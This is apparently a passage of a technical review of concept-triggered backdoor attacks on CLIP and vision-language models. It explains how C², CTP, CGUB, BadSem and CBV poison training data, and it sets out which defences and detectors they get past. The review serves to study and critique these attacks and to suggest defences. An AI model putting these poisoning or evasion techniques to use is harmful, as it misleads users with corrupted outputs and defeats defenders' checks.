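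Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the data and the training process. But a dishonest annotator who can change 1% of the labels could plant the same backdoor, as long as the victim fine-tunes the encoder in a similar way.

### Success rates on three datasets

The table gives results for the ViT-B/16 encoder with ten trigger concepts on each dataset. ASR here appears to be the share of test pictures scoring above the concept threshold that the model assigns to the target class.

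| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, C² (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.1 | 96.4–97.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 85.7 | 83.6–85.1 | 93.5–96.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 76.6 | 73.7–76.2 | 90.0–93.6 |

These ranges somewhat overstate the attack's success. The supplement lists 30 concepts for CIFAR-10, and the main results include only the ten with the highest ASR. The lowest ASR among the 30 was still 97.98%, so the selection makes little difference for CIFAR-10. The concepts for the other two datasets are also listed in descending order of ASR and may also have been selected from a longer list.

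The CIFAR-10 concepts include "oven", "clock", "air-conditioner" and "cushion". CIFAR-10 consists of pictures of vehicles and animals, each 32 pixels wide, and few if any of them can show an oven. The "oven" pictures are the 1% whose vectors point furthest in the direction that separates ovens from other things, perhaps certain trucks. The backdoor works for these concepts, but its trigger is a direction in the embedding space labelled with the concept's name, so an attacker could not count on activating it by putting a real oven in the scene.

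An attacker can also combine two concepts, so that a picture triggers the backdoor if its score for either one is high enough. On CIFAR-10, this gave attack success rates of 93.2% to 96.7% but lowered clean accuracy to between 93.4% and 95.6%, a drop that an alert customer might notice.

### Five defences

Two of the tested defences alter each incoming picture. ShrinkPad, from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), shrinks the picture and pads it back to its original size, so that a patch is no longer in the position it had during training. Autoencoder purification, from *Neural Trojans* (2017), replaces the picture with a reconstruction by a network trained on normal inputs, which tends to remove anything unusual.

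SCALE-UP, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), multiplies all pixel values by several factors and flags a picture if the predicted label stays the same, because triggers tend to survive this better than ordinary content. The C² supplement reverses the rule, describing clean pictures as the consistent ones. ABL (*Anti-Backdoor Learning*), by Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), sets aside the training examples the model learns fastest, which are usually the backdoored ones, and then makes the model unlearn them. The fifth defence is clean fine-tuning.

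The table gives ASRs for C² and for two of the baselines, BadNets and the Prompt BadCLIP attack by Bai and colleagues.

| Defence | BadNets, CIFAR-10 (%) | Prompt BadCLIP, CIFAR-10 (%) | C², CIFAR-10 (%) | C², CIFAR-100 (%) | C², Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| ShrinkPad | 1.6 | 88.8 | 100 | 94.3 | 84.7 |
| Autoencoder | 2.1 | 0.4 | 98.8 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
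| SCALE-UP | 1.1 | 0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 83.2 |
| ABL | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

ShrinkPad, the autoencoder and SCALE-UP unsurprisingly fail to stop C². All three are meant to act on what an attacker adds to an image and spare its natural content, but in C² the natural content is the trigger. Shrinking a photograph of a lake, for example, does not remove the lake. These results confirm that the defences rest on an assumption C² violates, but they are little evidence of how hard the backdoor is to remove from the model.

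ABL may have failed because it looks for training examples that the model learns unusually fast. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also relabel unaltered pictures. They found that the victim model was slow to fit the relabelled examples, so ABL would tend to miss them.

The fine-tuning result is much more surprising. After fine-tuning on clean data, C² keeps a 94.0% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 while BadNets falls to zero, even though a concept trigger should be easier to erase than a patch. A patch can survive because clean pictures never contain it. But some clean pictures contain a lot of water, and because they are correctly labeled, each one trains the model not to associate water with the target class.

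Perhaps the fine-tuning was too brief, or the clean data contained few pictures with the concept. Hu and colleagues define the clean part of their training set as the pictures that score below the threshold. If they also drew the defender's data from that part, it lacked the high-scoring pictures that could have corrected the model.

Prompt BadCLIP's ASR was 0.2% in Hu and colleagues' test, but when Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the same attack on another dataset, Caltech101, its ASR stayed at 98.9% on the classes it was trained on. The gap probably reflects which weights each team retrained. Prompt BadCLIP's backdoor lies in its prompt network, so it should disappear if the defender replaces the network with a newly trained classification layer. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they fitted the attack into their own set-up. Until someone does, the 0.2% is poor evidence that concept triggers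 are more durable than prompt backdoors.

### DECREE and SSL-Cleanse

Hu and colleagues also trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different concept as its trigger, and ran two detectors on them. One of them, DECREE, from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), flagged none of the models.

SSL-Cleanse flagged only the model with "mirror" as its trigger. This detector, by Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), groups the embeddings of unlabelled pictures into clusters and then, for each cluster, looks for a pattern that moves pictures from other clusters into it. If one cluster needs a much smaller or fainter pattern than the others, the encoder is suspect. In their tests on encoders trained without labels, its average detection rate was 82.2% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

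Both detectors search for a pattern of pixels, and C² never trains the model to respond to one. A defender with labelled clean pictures could run a more suitable check by using the attacker's own tool to score them for a few hundred concepts, then looking at the model's errors among the top 1% for each. If the model puts nearly all the pictures that score highest for "water" in one wrong class, it probably has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

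### Aeroplanes that were already aeroplanes

Some of the CIFAR-10 runs use "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target class. CIFAR-10 has an airplane class with 1,000 test pictures, so the pictures that score highest for the concept will mostly be of airplanes, and a model that labels them "airplane" is classifying them correctly.

Nothing in the published method prevents this. The relabelling rule applies to every picture above the threshold, so an aeroplane keeps the label "airplane". Hu and colleagues define ASR as the "accuracy of making incorrect predictions on poisoned datasets". Read literally, this definition would exclude an aeroplane classified as "airplane" but count one classified as "frog" as a success. They do not report removing pictures of the target class from the test.

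An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures pass the threshold and that 90 of them are aeroplanes, all of which the model recognises. Only the other ten test the attack. If $\omega$ is the share that already belongs to the target class, then

$$
\text{reported ASR}=\omega+(1-\omega)\times\text{true ASR}.
$$

| Of the ten other pictures, the model labels as "airplane" | True ASR (%) | Reported ASR (%) |
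|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 100 |
| Five | 50 | 95 |
| Four | 40 | 94 |
| None | 0 | 90 |

A model with no backdoor would have a reported ASR of 90%. A defence that removed more than half of the backdoor's effect would leave an ASR of 94%, the same as the figure for C² after fine-tuning. Even a perfect score of ten successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

The figure of 90 is made up, but the real overlap could easily be higher. CLIP separates aeroplanes from frogs and trucks very well, so the 100 pictures that point furthest towards "airplane" might all be aeroplanes, in which case the attacker would have changed almost no labels.

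The overlap probably affects the defence results in particular. Before any defence, the C² model in that comparison has a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 100%. Among the 30 CIFAR-10 concepts, only "airplane" has both values. "Airplane" is also the standard trigger according to the supplement, and the target class in the CIFAR-10 ablations. So the 94.0% after fine-tuning most likely comes from a run in which "airplane" is both trigger and target.

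The ASR figures for the rival attacks seem to exclude test pictures that already belong to the target class. These make up one tenth of CIFAR-10's test set, and even a perfectly repaired model would have an ASR of about 10% if they were included, because it would classify them correctly. After fine-tuning, BadNets has an ASR of only 0.0% and Prompt BadCLIP 0.2%. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor experiments, has a setting called "ASR_NoTarget", evidently for excluding such pictures. If Hu and colleagues also excluded them for C², the 94.0% stands, though it may then be based on a handful of pictures. If they did not, the 94.0% is not directly comparable with the 0.2%.

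If 100 test pictures from other classes were all classified as "airplane", clean accuracy on the full test set would fall by about one point. With "airplane" as the trigger, it fell by only 0.3 points, which suggests a large overlap. But a difference of this size could be chance, because clean accuracy varied between 96.3% and 97.8% in runs that differed only in the poisoning rate.

Counting pictures that already belong to the target class probably doesn't explain all of the attack's success. The attack also reached 100% on CIFAR-10 with triggers such as "oven" and "clock", which have no obvious connection with aeroplanes. Tiny-ImageNet is a firmer check because it has only 50 test pictures per class. If 1% of its 10,000 test pictures pass the threshold, at most half of them can belong to the target class. An ASR of 93.6% then implies a rate of at least 87% on pictures from other classes,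 and the 83.2% after fine-tuning implies at least 66%. The same bound can't be calculated for CIFAR-100, because each class has 100 test pictures and the target class could in theory fill the whole group.

C² therefore probably plants a working backdoor, and on Tiny-ImageNet a good part of it seems to survive fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 comparison, where the contrast looks largest, is the least reliable part of the evidence. Xu and colleagues leave the target class out of both the poisoning rate and the ASR, and measure clean accuracy on the full test set. For a fair test, which would be easy to run, they would also need to report the share of high-scoring pictures from other classes that an unpoisoned model already assigns to the target.

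### What a concept trigger costs the attacker

Water can easily appear in a user's picture by chance, but a checkered patch almost never does. If the backdoor fires on the 1% of pictures that score highest for a concept, and users' pictures resemble the training data, then roughly one ordinary user picture in a hundred may get the wrong label without any attacker involved. On a service that handles a million pictures a day, that could mean up to 10,000 errors. Someone would probably notice the pattern before long, since the mislabeled pictures would all be assigned to the same class and share a visible feature.

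Xu and colleagues describe the same problem for all backdoors that rely on natural features. The attacker relabels pictures from the same population as those users submit, so a model that has learned the false association will also apply it to innocent pictures. In their tests, older attacks of this kind often reduced clean accuracy by more than eight points to reach an ASR above 50%. Their own attack reaches an ASR of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and reduces clean accuracy by less than one point, because it searches for a feature that is rare and easy to learn, whether or not people have a word for it.

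The attacker also gives up control over individual pictures. A patch can be pasted onto any photograph, but if the trigger is water, an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog misclassified has to find one with enough water in it or edit some in. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* criticizes an earlier attack, which used combinations of objects as triggers, on the grounds that an attacker who depends on what pictures happen to contain can't use the backdoor freely. It therefore reports natural and manual success rates separately. C² has been tested only on natural activation.

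Editing a picture to add the trigger brings back many of the problems the attacker hoped to avoid. Xu and colleagues' attack uses a generative network to add the feature at test time, and that network requires the picture's true class. CAT lost about 40 percentage points when its trigger had to be delivered through an altered picture. Editing also leaves something artificial in the picture that purification methods could remove, though no one has tested whether they would.

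The other option is to stage a real scene with a physical object as the trigger. Hu and colleagues compare C² with an attack of this kind, which had attack success rates from 30.9% to 59.5% on CIFAR-10, where C² had 100%. The comparison leaves out the main advantage of a physical object, which is that the attacker can carry it into the scene and take it away.

Finally, the relabelled examples are visibly wrong, such as a photograph of a ship labelled "airplane". A clean CLIP could find many of them by comparing each label with its own prediction. It would miss aeroplanes relabelled "airplane", but those labels are correct and don't contribute to the attack. A lower poisoning rate leaves fewer wrong labels to find, and the reported ASR was still 100% for all three concepts tested when only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 pictures, was relabelled. However, only about ten test pictures would count as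 triggered at that threshold.

An audit of this kind helps a company that buys labels from an outside annotator and trains its own classifier, but not someone who downloads a finished model, because the attacker keeps the relabelled pictures. That user would have to check the model for suspicious errors one concept at a time.

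## Concept-guided attacks on models that generate text

C² makes a CLIP classifier mislabel pictures that already show a chosen concept. Shen and colleagues applied the same idea, in two attacks, to models that write captions and answer questions about pictures. Concept-Thresholding Poisoning (CTP) adds a set phrase to the caption whenever a picture shows enough of the concept. CGUB ("CBL-Guided Unseen Backdoor") makes the model stop naming something it used to recognise, such as a cat. The highest attack success rates are 100% for CTP and 98.9% for CGUB. Both figures call for some caution, because CTP's rates on the smaller datasets are probably based on a few dozen pictures at most, and some of CGUB's successes are captions that merely use a synonym for "cat".

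### From a picture to a sentence

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on these models, describes three main parts. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the picture into a list of vectors. An adapter converts those vectors into the kind that a language model uses for words. The language model then reads them together with the user's prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a picture $x$, a prompt $u$ and an output $o=(o_1,\dots,o_N)$, training lowers the loss

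$$
\ell(x,u,o)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1},x,u),
$$

which is small when the model finds each token of the correct answer likely, given the picture and the tokens before it.

Shen and colleagues train only the adapter and freeze the image encoder and the language model, a common practice that saves computing power, so their backdoors sit in the adapter. A defender who ran DECREE on the image encoder would be testing a part the attack never changed.

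An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model picks the target class. Generated text can be wrong in many ways, so each team has to define success. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) defines it as an output that contains the words the attacker wants, either alone or inserted anywhere in an otherwise normal sentence. CTP fits this definition, but a CGUB attack succeeds when a particular word is missing.

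The choice of target behavior affects the baseline, which is how often a clean model shows the same behavior. A clean model will almost never write "bad model with backdoor injection", the phrase that CTP inserts, so any appearance of it can be attributed to the backdoor. But a clean model quite often leaves out a word that another model would have used, so a missing word is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

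Damage to ordinary captions is also harder to measure than clean accuracy. The usual scores compare the model's caption with human-written captions for the same picture. One of them, CIDEr, gives more weight to wording distinctive of the picture. It is not a percentage, and good models score well above 100 on some datasets.

### Concept-Thresholding Poisoning

CTP begins, like C², by scoring every training picture for the trigger concept. The attacker trains a small classifier on the image encoder's features to imitate CLIP's judgement of which of 100 common concepts a picture shows. The threshold is set so that 1% of the training pictures exceed it. These form the poisoned set $\tilde D$, and the attacker inserts the phrase into their captions, turning each caption $o$ into $\tilde o$. The remaining pictures form the clean set $D$ and keep their captions. The model then trains on both sets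 with the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTP}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,u,o)\in D}\ell(x,u,o)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(x,u,\tilde o)\in\tilde D}\ell(x,u,\tilde o).
$$

The weight $\gamma$ increases the influence of the small number of poisoned examples. When the attack works, the model writes normal captions for pictures below the threshold and adds the phrase to captions for pictures above it. In question answering, the backdoored answer is "banana".

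The main tests use LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three captioning datasets. For CTP, the attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the percentage of above-threshold test pictures whose captions contain the phrase. BadNets pastes a fixed patch onto the picture, and Blended lays a second image faintly over the whole picture.

| | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
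| CIDEr, no attack | 104.8 | 92.9 | 137.8 |
| CIDEr, CTP | 97.9 | 83.8 | 118.0 |
| CIDEr, BadNets | 92.0 | 86.5 | 134.8 |
| CIDEr, Blended | 66.5 | 88.0 | 136.8 |
| ASR, CTP (%) | 100.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| ASR, BadNets (%) | 99.6 | 81.8 | 55.5 |
| ASR, Blended (%) | 96.1 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

CTP is about as effective as the attacks that add something to the picture. It also worked in question answering, where its ASR was 98.1% on LLaVA and 82.4% on BLIP-2. Results varied more with triggers other than the default, "dog". On BLIP-2, most concrete concepts reached at least 75%, while attributes ranged from 35.7% for "curved" to 100% for "yellow". The backdoor still partly worked when models trained on Flickr8k were tested on COCO pictures, with ASRs from 45.2% for "man" to 100% for "skateboard" and "dirt".

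The ASRs on Flickr8k must have been calculated from very few pictures. Its test set has 1,000, so a threshold that selects 1% should leave about ten, although Shen and colleagues use 30 in an example of how they count. When they tried four values of $\gamma$ on LLaVA, the ASRs were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which is consistent with three or six pictures. On Flickr30k, which also has 1,000 test pictures, the ASR of 95.8% is consistent with 23 successes out of 24. The attack clearly works, but a single picture could account for a ten-point gap between two concepts, or between CTP and a rival. The COCO result is more reliable because that test set has 5,000 pictures.

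In the test of $\gamma$, LLaVA never produced the phrase when $\gamma=1$. Someone who only contributes poisoned data to another person's training run can't set this weight, so on LLaVA, at a poisoning rate of 1%, CTP appears to need an attacker who runs the training. This matches the threat model Shen and colleagues state, in which the attacker has access to the data and the training pipeline. They also use the term "data poisoning", which could mislead readers into thinking that contributing poisoned data is enough.

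### The loss of caption quality on COCO

Shen and colleagues call the effect of their attacks on ordinary captions minimal in one place and moderate in another. On COCO, CTP lowered CIDEr by 19.8 points, or about 14%, while BadNets and Blended lowered it by three points or less. Of the five rival attacks, only VLOOD lowered it further, to 108.3.

One possible cause is that the model adds the phrase to captions where it doesn't belong. A picture just below the threshold looks much like one just above it, and a large $\gamma$ penalizes the model far more for leaving the phrase out than for adding it needlessly. On BLIP-2, where $\gamma$ was a hundred times smaller, CTP lowered the COCO score by only 4.6 points and still had an ASR of 96.2%. On LLaVA, though, CIDEr on Flickr8k went from 93.5 to 62.7, then to 101.6 and 97.9 as $\gamma$ rose, so something other than $\gamma$ must also matter.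 Counting the ordinary captions that contain the phrase would settle the question, but Shen and colleagues report only the caption scores.

A leak would expose the backdoor to users. Even without one, ordinary users will submit pictures above the threshold by chance, a problem CTP shares with C². They would then see a caption with an absurd phrase in the middle, which is harder to overlook than a wrong label. Shen and colleagues also tested inserting a web address, a more plausible goal for an attacker. On BLIP-2, the ASR with this text ranged from 50% to 100% across five concepts.

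### Purifying the picture and filtering the text

Shen and colleagues tested only one defence, autoencoder purification, and they show results only for CTP. After an autoencoder reconstructed the test pictures, the rival attacks collapsed, but CTP remained effective on all three datasets. CTP's survival was to be expected, as with C², because a trigger such as a dog in a photograph is ordinary content.

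Clean fine-tuning would have been a more demanding test, because each correctly captioned picture of a dog trains the adapter to leave out the phrase. Many users fine-tune downloaded models on their own data, so a released backdoor would have to withstand this in practice.

A defender can also ignore the picture and look at the text. Tran and Nguyen adapted ONION, the filter that Yao and colleagues had applied to poisoned captions, to check what a model writes. For each word $s_i$ in an output $s$, the filter computes

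$$
F_i=\mathrm{PPL}(s)-\mathrm{PPL}(s_{\setminus i}),
$$

where PPL is perplexity and $s_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without that word. A high value means that the sentence reads more naturally once the word is gone. The original ONION struggles with phrases of several words, so the adapted version, ONION-R, removes high-scoring words repeatedly until the remaining scores look like those of a normal sentence.

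ONION-R cut the ASR from 98.2% to 1.8% on TrojVLM, an attack that inserts a fixed phrase when the image contains a patch, and from 93.2% to 2.9% on VLOOD. Tran and Nguyen did not test CTP, but their example of the text these two attacks insert is "Bad model with backdoor injection", the same phrase that CTP uses. The filter does not use the image, so its result does not depend on whether a patch or a dog triggered the phrase. CTP's captions would very probably fail this check, even though the trigger is hard to find.

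The filter has less context to use in question answering, because if the whole answer is "banana", there is no surrounding sentence for the word to disturb. An attacker could also choose a phrase that reads naturally in a caption, but that phrase would occasionally appear in captions the attack did not affect, so its appearances would have to be counted differently.

### How CGUB suppresses a label

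In CGUB, the attacker removes every example whose caption contains the target label, here "cat", but does not edit the remaining captions. The attacker then trains the model in a way meant to damage its ability to generate "cat".

The attacker temporarily gives the language model a second output layer, built like a concept bottleneck model. Normally, the language model turns its internal vectors $H$ directly into scores for every word in its vocabulary. The added layer first computes how active each of 100 concepts is at every position in the sentence, $A=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}H)$. The concepts are short visual descriptions such as "soft fur", "pointed ears" and "long tail". A second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, then turns these activations into word scores.

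1. Train the concept layer and the adapter until the new layer writes captions much like those of the original output layer.
2. Find the concepts that contribute most to the word "cat", by reading off the largest entries in the row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to that word. The main experiments use the top 20.
3. Define the desired activations $\hat A$, which equal $A$ except that these 20 concepts are set to zero.
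4. Freeze the concept layer and train the adapter to lower the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGUB}}=\mathrm{MSE}(A,\hat A)+\lambda_{1}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(F_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,F_{\text{con}}\big)+\lambda_{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(F_{\text{con}}).
$$

5. Remove the concept layer, so that the released model has the same architecture as before.

Here $F_{\text{orig}}$ is the model with its original output layer and $F_{\text{con}}$ is the model with the concept layer. The first term, a mean squared error, pushes the activity of the chosen concepts towards zero. The second term measures how far the two layers' predictions differ. Lowering it makes the original layer follow the concept layer, which spreads the damage to the part the attacker will release. The third term is the ordinary captioning loss for the concept layer, averaged over the training data, and keeps that layer's sentences meaningful.

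Shen and colleagues tested the last two loss terms separately, on LLaVA with Flickr8k. Without the second term, the ASR for "cat" fell from 34.1% to 12.5%. Without the third, the model no longer produced usable captions. Even with the full loss, much of the effect does not carry over from the concept layer to the original layer. If the attacker kept the concept layer and used it to write the captions, the ASR for "cat" would be 98.9%, compared with 34.1% for the original layer.

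The target word is "unseen" only in step 4, the final stage of training, for which Shen and colleagues remove the captions with cats. They do not filter the data for step 1, and the concept layer probably could not learn which concepts point to "cat" if they did. LLaVA had also been trained on many examples of cats before the attack. CGUB therefore damages a word that the model has already learned.

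It isn't obvious why an attacker who controls the training would accept this restriction, since they could add as many cat pictures as they liked. The restriction might help the attacker if the victim demands to see the data from the final stage and finds nothing wrong with it. When Shen and colleagues dropped the restriction and replaced the victim word with arbitrary other words in the training captions, the ASR was 98% for "man" and 100% for "dog" and "beach".

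### Counting the captions without a cat

The test pictures are the COCO pictures that a clean model, fine-tuned on COCO, captions with the word "cat". The published counts imply that there are 176. An attack succeeds on a picture if the attacked model's caption does not contain "cat". All the ASRs in the table come from these pictures, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The CIDEr scores come from the full test set of each dataset.

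| | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, clean model (%) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| ASR, best adapted rival (%) | 11.9 | 4.0 | 27.3 |
| ASR, CGUB (%) | 34.1 | 70.5 | 98.9 |
| CGUB captions that name something else instead (%) | 31.3 | 60.8 | 71.6 |
| CIDEr, clean model | 104.8 | 94.0 | 137.9 |
| CIDEr, CGUB | 96.6 | 91.2 | 118.5 |

The clean model's rate on COCO is 0.0% by construction, because that model was used to select the test pictures. The fourth row comes from a second analysis, in which Shen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to sort the successes into three types. In a substitution, the caption names something else instead of the cat, as in "a dog eating a banana". In a synonym, it uses a word like "kitten", and in a disappearance, it leaves out the animal.

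Of the 174 successes on COCO, 126 were substitutions, 26 were synonyms and 22 were disappearances. A synonym such as "kitten" is still correct for a cat, so the attack caused an error in at most 148 of the 176 pictures, or 84.1%. The rate is 71.6% if the goal is to make the model mistake a cat for something else. Both rates are still high. The two smaller datasets had no synonyms, and most of the successes there were real confusions.

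The comparison with other attacks is of little use because BadNets, Blended and the rest need a trigger and were not designed to erase a word. Shen and colleagues adapted them by changing "dog" to "cat" in the training captions and checking, without any trigger, whether the word "cat" went missing. This training teaches a model to say "cat" more often, so there was no reason to expect the word to disappear. On COCO, 33 of the 49 successes listed for BadNets were synonyms. A fairer comparison would use a simple method with the same goal, such as directly training the model to avoid the word.

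The gap between CGUB and the adapted rival attacks was also much narrower on BLIP-2. With Flickr8k as the training data, the rivals reached between 47.1% and 48.8%, compared with 69.7% for CGUB and 2.8% for a clean model. Shen and colleagues don't explain why attacks that hardly worked on LLaVA made the word disappear about half the time on BLIP-2.

For other target labels, the ASR on LLaVA with Flickr8k ranged from 50.0% for "vase" to 76.3% for "woman". On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, it was 55.1% for "cat" but 98.8% for "black" and 94.5% for "white". The high rates for colours may reflect the measure more than the attack, because a description of a black dog can leave out "black" and still be right. The table gives no rate for a clean model to compare with.

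CGUB also affects labels it does not target. In the model trained to forget cats, the share of pictures whose captions left out "teddy" rose from 52% to 97%, and the share for "mouse" rose from 20% to 80%. The shares for six other labels, including "bus" and "knife", changed by at most seven percentage points. The 19.4-point drop in CIDEr over the whole COCO test set must also come mostly from worse captions of other things, because only a small share of the pictures show cats.

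In CGUB, the cat is both the trigger and the thing the model gets wrong, so the error appears for every user who submits a picture of a cat, whereas a patch backdoor stays inactive until someone adds the patch. mmPoison similarly made every search for sheep return aeroplanes. A buyer who tests the model on a standard set of everyday objects would notice that it can't name cats. A rarer target, such as one brand or one road sign, would be easier to miss, but CGUB depends on the model having learned which concepts indicate the target, which may be harder for something rare. Shen and colleagues report no defence test for CGUB. An output filter like ONION-R would probably not help, because "a dog eating a banana" reads as naturally as the correct caption.

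### Related attacks and what they count as success

Three other attacks on the same kind of model show how much the choice of trigger matters. The closest to CTP is *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, which appeared at an ICML workshop in 2025. Like CTP, it uses an encoder to score visual concepts and activates the backdoor when the target concept is present. In experiments on Flickr data, both concrete and abstract concepts worked as triggers, and the attack succeeded more often when the concept was stronger. This suggests that the backdoor activates gradually around a threshold, which is consistent with the idea that CTP's phrase could leak into captions of borderline pictures. The abstract calls for concept-aware defences but reports no success rates or defence results, so it is evidence that such triggers work but provides little evidence of how well they last.

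*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSem, an attack that uses a mismatch between the picture and the question as its trigger. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) keeps all captions correct and alters only the pictures. The table compares these two attacks with those by Shen and colleagues.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Trigger | Counted as success | ASR (%) |
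|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, captions on LLaVA | Data and training | A strong concept in the picture | A set phrase appears | 95.8–100 |
| CGUB, "cat" on LLaVA | Data and training | The target object itself | The word "cat" is missing | 34.1–98.9 |
| BadSem, four models | Part of the data | Question and picture disagree | A set word appears for at least one mismatch | 91.0–100 |
| CBV, four models | Part of the data | Faint noise on the picture | "Dog" appears in place of people | 83.6–87.7 |

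### A question that doesn't fit the picture

In one of BadSem's examples, the picture shows a cat wearing a green tie. The backdoored model answers "green" when asked what colour the cat's tie is, but "Bomb" when asked what colour the dog's tie is. The model has to compare the picture with the question to recognise the trigger, because neither is suspicious by itself and the words "cat" and "dog" are harmless in other questions.

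Zhong and colleagues made the mismatches from two public question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and GQA. They either edited the picture or changed a colour or object in the question. They kept a new pair only if at least two of three other models agreed that the thing in question was not in the picture.

With one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones, altering the questions gave an ASR of at least 99.2%, and altering the pictures gave 91.0% to 98.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than about 1.5 points. For object mismatches in the question, one poisoned example per hundred was enough for ASRs of 88.9% to 96.0% on the two models tested. Unlike CTP, the attack needs no special weight in the training loss.

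These rates use a generous definition. Each test picture comes with several possible mismatches, and Zhong and colleagues count a success if at least one of them produces the target word. Suppose each mismatch works half the time and a picture has four. If the tries are independent, the reported rate would be

$$
1-(1-0.5)^4\approx 94\%.
$$

The BadSem paper also defines a stricter measure, the share of all attempts that succeed, and plots how it rises with the poisoning rate. This measure is better suited to comparing BadSem with an attack that makes one attempt per picture.

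The backdoors sometimes fired on questions that did match the picture. With one poisoned example per 50 clean ones, object backdoors did this at most 1.1% of the time. Colour backdoors did it more often, up to 6.8% of the time on LLaVA. Adding correctly matched colour questions to the training data greatly reduced this, but an attacker who only supplies poisoned examples would have to slip those in too. Users might also activate the backdoor by mistake, which would expose it. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of children who call every tablet an iPad and people with colour blindness.

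BadSem doesn't teach the model to detect contradictions in general. Models trained on colour mismatches seldom reacted to object mismatches, and vice versa. Success rates in these cases were mostly between 1% and 15% and never above 21%.

Zhong and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model not to answer misleading or unsafe questions. The ASR stayed at 93% or higher and in many cases rose slightly. The second, fine-tuning on 500 clean examples, lowered the ASR by at most about ten points, leaving it between 81% and 100%. Fine-tuning probably had little effect because the questions in these datasets generally fit their pictures, so clean examples seldom contain a mismatch and the model gets little practice in answering one properly. In this respect BadSem is more like a checkered patch than like CTP, although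 its trigger is semantic.

A better defence would add questions that don't match the picture, with sensible answers, to the clean data. Another would use the attackers' filter, asking a second model whether the picture contains a dog before passing on a question about one. Zhong and colleagues tested neither defence. Purifying the picture can't help when the attacker has changed only the question.

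### Poisoned pictures with honest captions

In most attacks on captioning models, the poisoned captions don't fit their pictures. CBV addresses this weakness. Its trigger is a single pattern of faint noise, optimised to make CLIP's embedding of a picture match its caption less well. When the trigger is present, the model is meant to describe people as dogs.

Guo and colleagues make a poisoned training picture from an ordinary picture and its correct caption. A diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, repaints the most important region of the picture. At each step, the method steers the repainting towards CLIP's embeddings of a picture with the trigger and of a text that describes it. The result should still look like a normal photograph that fits its caption, but CLIP detects features of the trigger in it. A model trained on such pictures learns to connect those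 features with the caption's words. Adding the text as a guide raised the ASR by about 11 points.

With 5% of the data poisoned, CBV had ASRs between 83.6% and 87.7% on four models in captioning and question answering. Older attacks that keep labels correct reached between 5% and 15% in the same tests. Most of those come from image classification, where the model learns one label rather than a whole sentence. The attacks that also change the captions mostly did a little better than CBV, at 88% to 95%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, CBV's ASR was about 60%. The attack also lowered the quality of LLaVA's captions, with CIDEr falling from 131.2 to 121.1.

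Guo and colleagues also tested simpler triggers. In captioning, a patch reached 78.4% and plain noise 74.2%, compared with 84.3% for the optimised noise. Since plain noise has no particular effect on a clean model, most of the effect must come from the poisoned training.

The claim that the pictures are hard to spot rests on examples and image-quality scores. The average structural similarity to the original was 0.71, where 1 means identical, so the repainting changes the pictures a good deal. Guo and colleagues are right that looking natural is what counts, because a person inspecting the dataset wouldn't have the original to compare with. But they report no test with human inspectors or with an automatic filter that compares each picture with its caption. Such filters often use CLIP, and CBV pulls the poisoned picture's CLIP embedding towards a different picture and a different text, so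 a filter might detect a mismatch that people can't see.

The defences they did test were all developed for models other than captioning models of this type. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons from the network, had no effect on the attack even after removing 10% of them, by which point ordinary captions had begun to get worse. TIJO, a trigger-inversion method that searches for a pattern in the picture and the text together, detected about 30% of the backdoors. STRIP could not separate triggered pictures from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse gave low anomaly scores, as it had for Prompt BadCLIP's faint noise.

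That list omits clean fine-tuning and purification. Purification is the more serious omission because CBV's trigger is still added to the picture. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the autoencoder disabled Shadowcast, which also relies on faint changes to the pixels. CBV hides its poisoned training data better than CTP does, but when the attacker uses the backdoor, CBV's noise might not survive the autoencoder, while CTP's dog would.

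## How the reported robustness compares

Nobody has run the main attacks on CLIP and related models against a common set of defences. Of nine attacks published since 2023, only the two named BadCLIP are known to have been tested by anyone other than their own authors. About half of the possible pairings of attack and defence type have no known test. Where results exist, differences in set-up often affect them as much as differences between the attacks do.

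### Who has tested what

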